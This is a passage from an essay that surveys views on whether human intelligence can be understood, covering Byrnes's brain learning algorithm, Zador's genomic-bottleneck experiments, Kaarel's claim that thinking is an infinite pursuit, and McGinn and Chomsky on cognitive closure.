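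Newer evidence comes from atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by which genes are active in them. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, point out that the greatest variety of neurons is in deep regions such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko explain this by the same division into learning and steering. A learning system can grow by adding copies of what it already has, which takes few new genetic instructions. A job like swallowing needs its own circuit, because dozens of muscles must contract in the right order without letting food into the airway.

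But these atlases only count kinds of cell, and a few kinds of cell could perform many different computations. A computer chip, for example, has only a few kinds of transistor but can run very different programs. The repetition makes a short description of the cortex more likely, but the copies might be connected in important ways that take much longer to describe.

### Settings with no right values

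No learning algorithm is best at everything, as the step size in the one-weight program showed. Byrnes agrees but does not think this matters much. Someone who has seen A, B and C occur in that order ten times will expect C after the next A and B. Byrnes asks what a learner should expect after seeing the sequence only twice, or after seeing it 72 times and then seeing A and B twice without C.

One simple rule estimates the chance of C as (n + a)/(N + 2a), where N is the number of times B has followed A, n is the number of times C came next, and a sets how cautious the learner is. With a = 1, the estimate is 75 per cent after two sequences, and 96 per cent after the 72 with two exceptions. With a = 5, the estimates are 58 and 92 per cent. After 1,000 sequences without an exception, the choice of a would hardly matter, because the estimates would be 99.9 and 99.5 per cent. A learner that gave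 more weight to recent events would lose confidence faster after the two exceptions, which would help in a world where patterns often change but hurt in a stable one.

Byrnes mentions other settings of this kind, such as how long to keep memories and how similar two situations must be before a learner reasons about one from the other. He concedes that no simple theory will identify the best values or predict exactly how fast a learner will master a subject. But he argues that a wide range of values works. Nobody found the ideal settings for AlphaZero, and it still played far better than any human. If ideal settings had let it reach the same level after 20 million practice games instead of 40 million, training would have been perhaps 12 hours shorter.

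This is a good reply if settings only make learning somewhat faster or slower, for example by halving the training time. But a method can be so slow that it is useless, like the blind search for proofs, which does succeed eventually. Another participant in the discussion objected that evidence can only favour hypotheses a learner is able to form, and that no amount of it would lead a chimpanzee to general relativity. If cortex works in much the same way in chimpanzees and humans, the difference may come from things Byrnes would count as settings or architecture, such as how much cortex there is and how its areas connect. In that case, some settings may determine what an animal can ever learn. Kaarel replied that knowing a newborn's algorithm would explain little about how people learn once they have language and mathematics.

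### Evolved training signals

A learning algorithm also needs a signal of how well it is doing, such as the error in the one-weight program. In an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific signals, so that different parts of the cortex learn what the animal needs. He now builds on Byrnes's division of the brain, with the steering subsystem supplying the training signals.

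Survival would be a poor training signal, because an animal that died could not learn from it. Marblestone suggests that evolution instead made many intermediate things rewarding, including food, warmth, play and exploration. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns. The two species could then learn very different skills with much the same learning machinery.

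It is harder to see how a fixed circuit could respond to learned ideas. Someone may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, but her genes could not specify in advance that she would learn the concept of a scientist or which neurons would represent it. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors". Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughing, crying or fleeing, from the activity of the learning subsystem. Babies laugh when they sense a little danger but are otherwise safe, as when someone tickles them. An assessor that has learned to predict this laughter could later respond to a joke, which involves no physical danger.

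Marblestone finds some support in fruit flies for the idea of many separate signals. The flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain area where flies learn associations. But he says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and he thinks testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

If this account is correct, a complete theory of the human mind needs both a learning algorithm and a list of training signals, which may be long. Byrnes doubts that every signal has a tidy explanation. Evolution could have kept an instinct because it helped in 500 situations that ancestral humans typically met and did harm in only 499 others. People could then understand how humans learn without understanding why humans care about exactly the things they do.

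### Innate wiring

Zador draws a different conclusion from the small size of the genome. He agrees that the genome cannot list the brain's connections, but points out that a short rule can wire a large network without any learning. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. He argues that genomes contain much richer wiring rules and that most animal behaviour comes from these rules rather than from a clever learning algorithm.

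A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked neural activity in fish throughout development. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. Zador thinks natural selection favours such abilities because an animal that is nearly competent at birth will usually outcompete one that needs a month to learn the same things.

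In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) used artificial neural networks to test whether a short description can hold a skill. A large network performed a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a small network served as its genome. Each neuron in the digit-reading network had a ten-bit label, like a set of molecular tags on a cell. The small network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network one connection at a time.

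The researchers wanted to minimise J = E₀(G) + γH(G). Here G is the genome, E₀(G) is the large network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, they chose a genome size and then reduced the error. They trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They used this imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point. For the digits, they repeated the cycle 500 times.

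| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections would get about 10 per cent right on either task. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where the large network played from the start almost as well as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result on two other tasks, where the networks performed as well as directly trained ones but were far more compressible.

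These results weaken the argument that a small genome implies a brain that mostly learns, because a short description can evidently hold a specific skill. But brains would need far more compression. Alexei Koulakov, another of the researchers, estimates it at 400,000-fold in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* and says that technology cannot yet match this. The skills also did not always transfer. A genome for photographs helped with house numbers, but one for digits did not help with pictures of clothing. Unlike biological evolution, the method also writes what a network has learned back into its genome.

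The experiment also shows that something small can still be hard to understand. The genome that gave 94 per cent accuracy on digits consists of 1,973 numbers, compared with 636,010 in the full network. But those 1,973 numbers are themselves the weights of trained networks, and a person who read them all would still not know why they work.

Much of Zador's evidence is compatible with Byrnes's view, because swimming and fleeing could depend on the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find innate circuits. The two disagree more about the cortex. Humans have a cortical area that specialises in faces, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Zador believes that innate circuitry provides a scaffolding on which each animal learns particular faces. Marblestone's account suggests another explanation, which is that the superior colliculus, a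 part of the brainstem that can detect faces without learning, could direct the cortex to learn about them. An experiment would count against Byrnes's view only if it showed the cortex itself doing something useful before it had learned anything.

### An algorithm that nobody has written down

Byrnes thinks that whenever the cortex does something useful, there must be an understandable reason why it helps, and that people could write a program to do the same thing. He accepts that evolution may have built parts of the brain in ways that are practically impossible to explain in detail. For example, neuroscientists have struggled to understand how a small cluster of neurons in crustaceans produces the rhythm that drives the stomach, but the rhythm itself is simple, and a programmer could produce one with a single line of code. Byrnes even expects human intelligence to be easier to explain than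 the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain. Any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might help in a situation that arises once in five generations.

The stomach rhythm may be too easy an example, because anyone who can describe a rhythm already knows how to make one. The cortex's job is also easy to describe, roughly as learning to predict events and choose good actions, but that description doesn't explain how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about handaxes and reactors is a better reason to expect an explanation, and it applies to the cortex in particular if that is where people solve problems they did not evolve to solve.

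In the post that announced the end of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes says that learning enough about the brain to build something like it is far easier than understanding the brain. He compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Many people can do that without knowing why the training works so well, so the standard he sets is closer to specifying the algorithm than to understanding it. But he also expects to find an explanation of why the brain's algorithm works.

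So far, nobody has even specified the algorithm. A commenter on Kaarel's notes complained of hearing a lot about brain algorithms without ever seeing one stated. Byrnes gives only an outline, saying that a brain-like AI would differ from any known algorithm but would share much with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning in the respects that matter for safety. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and a learned model of the world helps predict what will happen.

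Current AI shows that short learning rules can produce great ability, which makes a short rule in the brain more plausible. But artificial networks usually need much more data than children do. Zador mentions one that trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. Children may need less data because the brain has a better learning rule, because it starts with useful wiring, or both. The more this difference comes from the initial wiring, the less a short learning rule would explain.

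## The view that thinking is as inexhaustible as mathematics

Kaarel thinks that even if neuroscientists wrote down the brain's learning algorithm, they would still have understood almost nothing of what there is to understand about thinking. The first of the eight notes in his *An Advent of Thought*, posted in March 2025, is titled "thinking can only be infinitesimally understood". He compares people who want a definitive account of intelligence to people looking for "the grand theorem of math". Mathematicians keep proving theorems, but none expects to prove one that completes the subject. Kaarel typically gives each of his claims a probability of at least 85 per cent, though he warns that they are largely right or wrong together.

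### What makes a pursuit infinite

Kaarel calls a pursuit infinite if the work that remains is always more important, in total, than the work people have done so far. He pictures someone collecting pieces whose masses represent their importance. The collector can pick up only finitely many pieces in any length of time. In an infinite pursuit, the total mass of the pieces is infinite, so whatever has been collected is an infinitesimal fraction of it.

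Infinitely many pieces can have a finite total weight. If they weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they total 1, and the collector can get as close to finishing as he likes. If they weigh 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also become lighter without limit, but their total is infinite, because the third and fourth pieces together weigh more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Kaarel allows such grouping, and says that an infinite pursuit then presents endlessly many challenges of at least some fixed importance. But each group here contains twice as many pieces as the one before, so the collector would make slower and slower progress, and the pursuit would become less and less rewarding even though it is infinite.

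A task can also go on forever without being infinite in this sense. Kaarel imagines someone who wakes up every day in a locked room containing only a button, and gains one unit of value each day he presses it. He always has more presses ahead of him than behind him, but after the first day nothing about the task is new. Kaarel therefore measures progress by "genuine novelty" rather than the number of presses. He is not quite happy with this and considers another definition, on which a pursuit is infinite only if people can never finish working out how to go about it. Pressing the button doesn't meet this definition, because everyone already knows how to do it.

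His examples of finite problems include settling a typical conjecture, building a particular kind of house and coming up with special relativity. His infinite pursuits include mathematics, technology and the study of thinking, as well as writing novels, being funny and cooking mushroom pies. He also defines a weaker category, calling a pursuit "practically infinite" if the important work remaining will exceed what anyone in this universe could ever get done. He thinks his later arguments probably need only the still weaker claim that a thousand years of human research would not come close to finishing the pursuit. Both claims are easier to believe because they do not require anything to be literally infinite.

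### From mathematics to thinking and back

Kaarel starts from the claim that mathematics is infinite. He means that the theorems nobody has proved will always be worth more in total than the ones people have proved, and that the same is true of mathematical objects and ideas for proofs. This is a stronger claim than that there are infinitely many provable statements, since most of those are as dull as 1 + 1 = 2. He offers little argument for it and says he is far from content with his justification. He mostly appeals to the impression, which mathematics gives today and would have given in 1900, that people have understood far less than is left to understand. Mathematicians have not run out of work since 1900, but a very large finite subject would give the same impression to people still near the beginning.

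Kaarel argues that if mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do it, because mathematical ideas are also tools. People who counted and measured things came to treat numbers as objects in their own right. Later mathematicians did the same with functions, which turn numbers into other numbers, and then with whole spaces of functions. Each new object gave them new ways to solve problems, so an endless supply of objects worth finding would also be an endless supply of methods. Kaarel argues for this step more fully than for the others. In the second note, *infinitude spreads*, he extends it to every infinite pursuit, though he allows in a footnote that the rule may only usually hold. Blind search for proofs seems to be an exception, because it can be described in one sentence. Kaarel replies that a method should be judged by how quickly it proves things, so his claim must be that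 no finite method is a good one.

Kaarel moves from doing mathematics to thinking in general by arguing that mathematicians do not think in some special way. He says it would be bizarre if getting better at thinking were infinitely easier than getting better at mathematical thinking. Pointing out that mathematical thinking is part of thinking would not be enough. The example in *infinitude spreads* is an imaginary pursuit that consists of tic-tac-toe and mathematics, each with half of the total importance. Someone who masters tic-tac-toe has finished half of this pursuit without doing any mathematics. To exclude such cases, he requires the infinite pursuit to be "faithfully" part of the larger one, but suggests several meanings for the word and does not settle on one.

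Kaarel defines technology broadly, including words and mathematical concepts as well as inventions that help people think, such as writing, textbooks and the scientific method. On this definition, if people can always find better ways to think, they can always find new technologies.

Kaarel argues from technology back to mathematics mainly by analogy. "The vibes are very similar, in the relevant way," he writes. People invent both machines and mathematical objects to do things with them. An engineer can think of an engine in terms of its parts or its function, and a mathematician can think of the real numbers as built from fractions or as whatever obeys certain rules. Kaarel also argues that mathematics is a big part of technology, and that a big part of something infinite must be infinite too. This second argument works if mathematics keeps a fixed share of technology, since even 1 per cent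 of an infinite total is infinite. But he does not show that its share won't shrink towards zero as technology grows.

A loop of this kind can show at most that all of these pursuits are infinite or that none of them is. In the discussion under Kaarel's notes, the commenter Ishual points out that the rules also work backwards, so if there is a finite answer to how one should do something, the thing itself is finite. Readers who start out confident that good thinking has a finite explanation could conclude that mathematics is finite or, more plausibly, that one of the steps is wrong.

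### Looking for a formula behind thinking

Kaarel considers the objection that something simple might still lie behind all this variety, and answers it by describing how people make concepts. They generalise, draw analogies, sharpen vague ideas, or look for something that would play a particular role. For example, mathematicians wanted to know which networks of points and lines one can draw on paper without any lines crossing. The concept of a minor, a smaller network made by deleting or merging parts of a larger one, made a neat answer possible. The drawable networks are exactly those with neither of two small networks as a minor. One has five points, all joined to one another. The other has two groups of three points, with each point joined only to the three points in the other group. Kaarel doubts that any single procedure underlies all the ways people arrive at such concepts.

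If Kaarel had to explain thinking in eleven words, he would say "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". This is about as informative as Sutton's formula of producing variations and keeping the good ones, and Kaarel does not claim otherwise. He notes that a human follows his formula far better than a computer the size of Jupiter that searches naively through programs, but the formula does not explain why.

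He similarly objects to describing a mind as an approximation to some ideal reasoner, such as one that uses Solomonoff's prior. He compares this to calling a theorem an approximate grand formula for mathematics. An "approximate universal prediction algorithm" for the weather might be a species that evolves, develops language, studies physics, invents computers and eventually writes good weather simulations. The description would be accurate but would leave out nearly everything that made the forecasts possible.

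Jonas Hallgren asked in the discussion whether thinking, thinking about how to think, and the levels above might share some structure that people could study. Kaarel answered that every step up raises another inexhaustible question. Even if so, the levels could still have something in common, and Byrnes's learning algorithm is one candidate because it is meant to work at every level. Kaarel also admits in a footnote that "there's a unity to being good at things", and that this is hard to explain on his view. If thinking is a vast collection of different tools, it is surprising that a species that evolved to make handaxes could also build reactors.

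### Machines that do mathematics

Someone might hope to build a mathematical machine with a fixed structure that people understand, leaving it only the content to learn. For example, it might start from some axioms and keep deriving new statements by a few simple rules. Kaarel thinks that a machine that kept to its fixed structure would need more computing power than would fit in our galaxy to make any real progress, and that one that made progress with less must have invented new ways of thinking. People who understood its original structure would then not understand how it does mathematics.

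The rotations of a cube show how much a new way of thinking can help. Kaarel uses them to illustrate how much harder it is to understand something than to specify it. Any of the six faces can end up on top, and the cube can then sit in four positions, so there are 24 rotations. A machine could store each one as a table of coordinates, but a person may notice that the cube has four long diagonals and that each of the 24 ways to rearrange them corresponds to exactly one rotation. Suppose she wants to know how many rotations first bring the cube back to its starting position on the third repetition. Such a rotation must leave one diagonal where it is and move the other three round in a cycle, in one direction or the other. There are four diagonals to leave alone and two directions, so she can count eight rotations without checking all 24.

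The diagonals do not appear in the specification, and someone used to them thinks in terms of diagonals as well as about them. Kaarel believes that serious mathematics requires this repeatedly. For instance, Fermat stated his last theorem, which is about whole numbers, in 1637, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s using modular forms and other ideas that nobody had in Fermat's time. A machine that could invent such ideas and reason with them would soon be made up largely of ideas it had invented.

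Kaarel overstates the first half of the dilemma when he says that a machine with a fixed structure will never settle an interesting open problem. William McCune's program EQP did so in 1996. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether three particular equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. EQP applied fixed rules to equations for about eight days and proved that they do. People had already reduced the question to a simpler one, but the program found the proof itself. However, a fairly short chain of equations was enough to settle this problem, and similar methods have not worked for most of mathematics. Kaarel could more safely claim that such machines do not get very far.

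Kaarel is about 93 per cent confident in his general picture of thinking, but finds it "less clear" whether anyone could make an understandable machine that proves impressive theorems with a realistic amount of computing power.

The second half of the dilemma is stronger, but it implies only that knowing the original structure is not enough. People might then study what the machine invented, as students learn calculus without having invented it. Byrnes could accept this half completely, because he claims only that people can understand the learning algorithm.

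### A newborn's algorithm and the laws of physics

Kaarel answers Byrnes by comparing a newborn's learning algorithm to the laws of physics. Suppose someone asks how the universe came to contain so many complicated things, and a friend replies that if she starts with certain physical laws and a random state and waits long enough, she will probably see atoms, galaxies and living creatures. The friend may be right, but he has not explained how stars form, how evolution works or how any creature could invent mathematics. Kaarel suspects that knowing the learning algorithm would be much like knowing those laws. It would describe the conditions in which thinking develops without explaining much about how it develops.

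Kaarel also thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave babies anything close to the best method for doing mathematics, since evolution can hardly even invent the wheel. He expects that the parts of a newborn's brain that matter for learning are already very complicated. Byrnes's defenders might reply that people can reprogram themselves to use whatever better method exists. Kaarel answers that, if so, the original algorithm would no longer deserve its special place in the explanation.

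There is evidence for each side. Babies born 10,000 years ago presumably had much the same learning algorithm as babies today, but none of them grew up to do algebra. The algorithm can't explain that difference, which comes from what people have invented and taught one another since. Yet chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, however much anyone teaches them. This difference between chimpanzees and humans must come from their brains, and a newborn's learning algorithm may help to explain it.

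The comparison with physics is unfair in one respect, because people can sometimes show that a learning algorithm will work, as they can for the one-weight learner, but nobody can derive from the laws of physics that life will appear. Those laws would apply just as well to a universe of thin gas. If Byrnes finds a similar explanation for why the brain's algorithm works, knowing the algorithm will be more like knowing how natural selection works than like knowing the laws of physics. But if people find the algorithm and can't explain why it works, Kaarel's comparison will look much stronger.

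Kaarel does not deny that a short text could specify a very capable mind. He thinks that making an artificial copy of a newborn's mind that could run at 100 times human speed is "almost certainly a finite problem", and that researchers might solve it by studying the structures babies learn with. He is even fairly sure that some 1,000-line program, on an ordinary laptop with internet access, would start a process that took over the world.

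These concessions give Byrnes most of what he needs to forecast whether people will build brain-like AI. Kaarel instead wants to know what a mind will become if it keeps finding new ways to think. He doubts that anyone could foresee this from a specification, just as someone who knew the position and momentum of every atom when life began would not know from that what evolution would be doing billions of years later. For the same reason, he expects people will never have a finished method for safely making minds more intelligent, and will have to deal with new problems for as long as minds keep improving.

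He does not conclude that studying thought is pointless. A theorem can be important even if it is an infinitesimal part of mathematics, and one research project on thinking can be much better than another. In *infinitude spreads*, he guesses that more than half of all philosophical progress has come since 1700, and perhaps since 1875. He counts the ideas that founded probability theory, computer science and information theory as part of that progress. But he measures knowledge as a share of an infinite total, and any finite amount is the same infinitesimal share, so his measure cannot show whether people understand thinking better than they did in 1700.

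### How one should think and how humans learn

In *infinitude spreads*, Kaarel includes "how does learning work?" among the questions that may be infinite because "How should one think?" is. But the two questions can be separate. A psychologist could find out how people choose chess moves without knowing the best way to play. Researchers might discover how babies learn even if there are endless ways to learn better.

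Kaarel anticipates this objection and replies that human thinking is already extremely rich, because people have spent so long collecting words, concepts and methods. That richness makes thinking hard to understand, but it doesn't make it infinite. He accepts that humanity as it is now probably has a finite description, though a big one. A subject with a finite description can still be inexhaustible. For example, a few axioms specify the whole numbers, and number theorists may never run out of good questions about them. But there are infinitely many whole numbers, whereas the people alive today will have only a finite number of thoughts. For human thinking as it is now, the claim that people could not finish the work in a thousand years is easier to defend than the claim that the work has no end.

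A better reason for joining the questions is that people change how they think by studying it. *infinitude spreads* compares this to improving a game while playing it. After statisticians developed p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, scientists began to reason with them, and earlier accounts of scientific reasoning went out of date. Any account of how educated adults think could go out of date in the same way. This is much less of a problem for an account of newborns, whose brains develop from a genome that changes only over many generations. A correct description of a newborn's learning algorithm would stay correct whatever people learned from it.

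### What counts as important

Kaarel himself says that whether a pursuit is infinite depends on how one measures importance. Mathematics may seem finite to someone who only wants a proof of one theorem. Ishual illustrates the point with an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last, and a game that awards half a point for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. A player who solves ten puzzles has 99.9 per cent of the points but still has infinitely many puzzles left. Ishual later acknowledged that Kaarel's remarks about measures already cover this case. Ishual also suggests that mathematics will seem finite to people who are fighting to secure their future, and infinite to people whose future is secure enough to enjoy.

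Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, thinks a pursuit is infinite partly because of the pursuer's taste. Mathematics contains endless possible constructions, and people find only a few of them interesting, depending on their taste. Exploring those teaches people something, which makes them interested in others they would have ignored before. If Bagiński is right, mathematics may be inexhaustible partly because people keep finding new things to care about. Kaarel observes that people are drawn to whatever still confuses them. This could also explain the impression his argument starts from. Mathematicians spend most of their time on what they have not yet understood, so the unfinished part of their subject would seem large to them whether or not it was infinite.

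Kaarel considers letting the measure of importance change as people learn more. People might then never be more than, say, a third of the way through an infinite pursuit by the standards they held at the time. But this could make almost anything count as infinite. Even for tic-tac-toe, someone could claim that the most important part is always whatever players have not yet studied. To avoid this, he would need a reason for each change other than that work remains.

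His example of tic-tac-toe and mathematics shows that how much of intelligence people have understood depends on how its parts are weighted. If the brain's learning algorithm counts for half, people who understood it would be halfway to understanding intelligence, even if the other half were endless. If the algorithm is one of infinitely many pieces of similar weight, they would have barely started. Byrnes says he doesn't much care about the finer differences between learning algorithms that work, while Kaarel cares most about where thinking will go next. They could not find out which of these matters more by experimenting on brains.

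### Understanding without predicting every outcome

Kaarel thinks that finding the fundamental laws of physics is probably a finite task but that physics as a whole is infinite, because physicists keep creating new things to study, such as lasers, electric circuits and new materials. He could likewise treat a newborn's learning algorithm as a finite discovery within the infinite subject of thinking. He and Byrnes would then agree about what people can discover, though Kaarel would still regard the algorithm as a tiny part of the subject.

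Evolution is a closer parallel to learning than physics is, since it also builds up complicated things step by step. The theory of natural selection explains why living things suit their surroundings, and a person can learn its main idea in a few minutes. Nobody could have predicted giraffes from the theory alone, but with additional facts it can support quite specific predictions. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth must exist with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. Darwin understood something general about evolution, although he knew nothing about genes and most of biology had yet to be discovered.

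An account of the brain's learning algorithm would deserve similar credit if it allowed predictions like Darwin's. For example, it might let us predict which experiences would lead a child to form a new concept. This would be a fair test of Byrnes's view, but nobody can run it until someone has written the algorithm down.

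## The view that parts of the mind are closed to human understanding

Kaarel expects people to keep learning about thinking forever, but some philosophers think that certain facts about the mind will stay out of reach however long people study them. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but this does not make electrons any less real or natural.

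Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reject McGinn's conclusion but explain what it would require beyond ordinary ignorance. The obstacle to understanding would have to lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe does not qualify, because it results from our location, and a more intelligent creature living here would do no better. The obstacle would also have to be one of principle, so a question that people could answer but never get round to answering does not count.

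### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has solved them yet, and mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. Critics call the view that such mysteries exist "mysterianism", but Chomsky thinks "truism" would be a better name. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues that anyone who accepts modern biology should expect mysteries. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, he argues, if genes give people a capacity for certain kinds of thought, they must exclude other kinds.

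Chomsky's best-known example is a rat in a maze. In the version described in the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, the rat must turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh, eleventh and so on). Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but Chomsky says that no amount of training would get one through this maze, because a rat has no concept of a prime number. He does not cite an experiment, though the claim is plausible. A fair test would have to continue past the branches the rat had practised, since it might otherwise succeed by memorizing the turns.

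Mysteries in this sense are relative to a species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and Chomsky supposes that a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy. But it is hard for a species to recognise its own mysteries, because someone who happens to lack a concept makes the same mistakes as an animal that could never acquire it. Many people who lived before anyone had defined prime numbers would probably have failed in the prime-number maze too, yet a ten-year-old can now learn the rule in one lesson.

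Chomsky also argues from the history of physics. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build it from parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd. In Chomsky's view, physicists got used to the absurdity without removing it, and lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making their theories about it intelligible.

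McGinn draws a different lesson from the same period. The philosopher John Locke believed that a true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn says it now looks as if Locke was wrong. The disagreement is less about physics than about what counts as understanding. If explaining and predicting are enough, people understand gravity rather well. They can calculate what the tides would be like if the Moon were twice as heavy. Einstein later replaced Newton's action at a distance with curved spacetime, which is no easier to picture but lets people predict more.

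### Consciousness and the brain

In his argument about consciousness, McGinn assumes that the brain has some natural property, which he calls P, that explains why there is experience at all. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, but he argues that neither will work.

When people examine their own experience, they notice pains and colours but not how these depend on the brain. They can also form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. A general theory of consciousness would have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. McGinn thinks nobody could understand that explanation without knowing what the experience is like, which no human does. He concludes that a general theory is beyond us, even if we could explain how our own brains produce experience.

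A scientist who looks at a brain sees its shape and colour and, with instruments, the activity of its cells, but never an experience. Our senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any arrangement of things in space that would explain why there is consciousness. Scientists infer things they can't see, but he believes they do this by extending what they can see, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. They also introduce only what they need to explain their data. Physical causes are enough to explain physical data about the brain, so no one would ever need to introduce P to explain that data.

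McGinn concludes that P is closed to us but may be quite simple. Consciousness evolved early and is widespread among animals, and he suspects that it has a less complicated explanation than language does. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be baffled if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. More neurons would not remove this limit, though they would remove the mundane sort that Byrnes allows for.

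The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim that people could never infer P from purely physical data. Physicists arrived at curved spacetime through mathematics, although it is not a smaller version of anything people have seen. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem tied to perception or introspection, and that a mind that thought about the brain in such terms might solve the problem. He imagines this mind as very unlike ours, but he does not show why people, who have used mathematics so successfully on matter, could not also use it to connect brains with experience. Researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing while recording their brain activity. McGinn could answer that this would only produce a list of correlations, but these data would include reports of experience, and his argument covers only purely physical data.

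Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might produce one and find that it never makes intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the second, since physicists can calculate how particles behave but cannot imagine one particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn shows at most that a theory of consciousness would baffle us, but concludes that we could never find it.

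This is a fair criticism of part of McGinn's 1989 argument. When he challenges readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery, he relies on their intuitions. His claim about inference is different, because it concerns which concepts scientists would have reason to introduce. He also denies that the right theory would leave us baffled. He thinks that if God handed us P, we would see how it solved the problem.

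### Where learning and problem-solving fit

None of these writers claims that the brain's learning algorithm is closed to us. In his 1989 article, McGinn argues only that the link between brain and consciousness is closed. He says that people are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and have some ability to form theories of language. Vlerick and Boudry report that he later added meaning, the self, free will, knowledge gained by reason alone and knowledge in general to the list of closed topics. Free will is a surprising addition, since in 1989 he had called the concept incoherent rather than mysterious. Knowledge in general is the closest of these to learning, but asking what makes a belief count as knowledge is different from asking how a brain acquires it.

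McGinn's reasons for pessimism about consciousness also do not apply to learning. Anyone can watch a child learn to tie a shoelace, and neuroscientists can measure the strengthening of connections between neurons. These are physical events, and McGinn holds that everything physical has a physical explanation. According to Vlerick and Boudry, his later theory is that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws. A learning rule that adjusts the connections between neurons is an explanation of that kind.

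Chomsky is most doubtful that humans can understand free choice and what he calls the creative use of language. People constantly say new things that suit their circumstances, but he denies that the circumstances cause them to do so. In *The Galilean Challenge*, an essay in *Inference*, he reports considerable progress in understanding a speaker's knowledge of a language, but regards the free use of that knowledge as a mystery. Researchers might therefore explain how a child comes to know English and still have no idea why she chose to say one thing rather than another.

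Descartes, who first stressed this creative use of language, thought that no machine could reproduce it. Language models now produce new and suitable sentences, so he was probably wrong about what people can build. But Chomsky doubted that people could explain this use of language, and nobody can fully explain how the models do it.

Chomsky lists inference and theory construction among the subjects that scientists should investigate. In *Linguistics and Brain Science* (2000), he called understanding the brain and the higher mental faculties a very remote goal, but did not call it impossible. In his 2014 lecture, he was more doubtful about understanding the highest kinds of problem-solving. He said that we know little more about artistic and scientific creativity than a 16th-century Spanish physician did, and that we do not even know whether people can understand such things. This is the closest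 he comes to claiming that intelligence is closed to us, but he leaves the question open.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor is the hardest of the three to classify. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that any mind with a built-in structure must have limits on what it can think, which he called epistemic boundedness. He was also pessimistic about research on problem-solving, but for a different reason. He thought that vision and the recognition of grammar depend on specialised systems that each use only a little information. But when people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant, and even botany could bear on a question in astronomy. Fodor thought that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anyone understands it. He considered such processes very hard to study, but he did not attribute the difficulty to a concept that humans cannot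 form.

In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review for the London Review of Books, Fodor summarises McGinn as holding that the mystery of consciousness extends to how thoughts can be about things. If a complete theory of intelligence had to explain that, part of the theory would be closed to us too. But biologists can explain how a bee learns which flowers contain nectar without settling how something in the bee's brain can be about flowers.

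In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017), Michael Vlerick discusses how philosophers have moved from facts about human biology to limits on science. Anyone who wanted to use such reasoning to show that we cannot understand intelligence would need something like the following steps:

1. Evolution gave the human mind a built-in structure.
2. Any structure that enables a mind to form some ideas prevents it from forming others.
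3. So there are ideas that human minds cannot form.
4. Some truths can be explained only by means of those ideas.
5. The truth about how people learn and solve problems is one of them.

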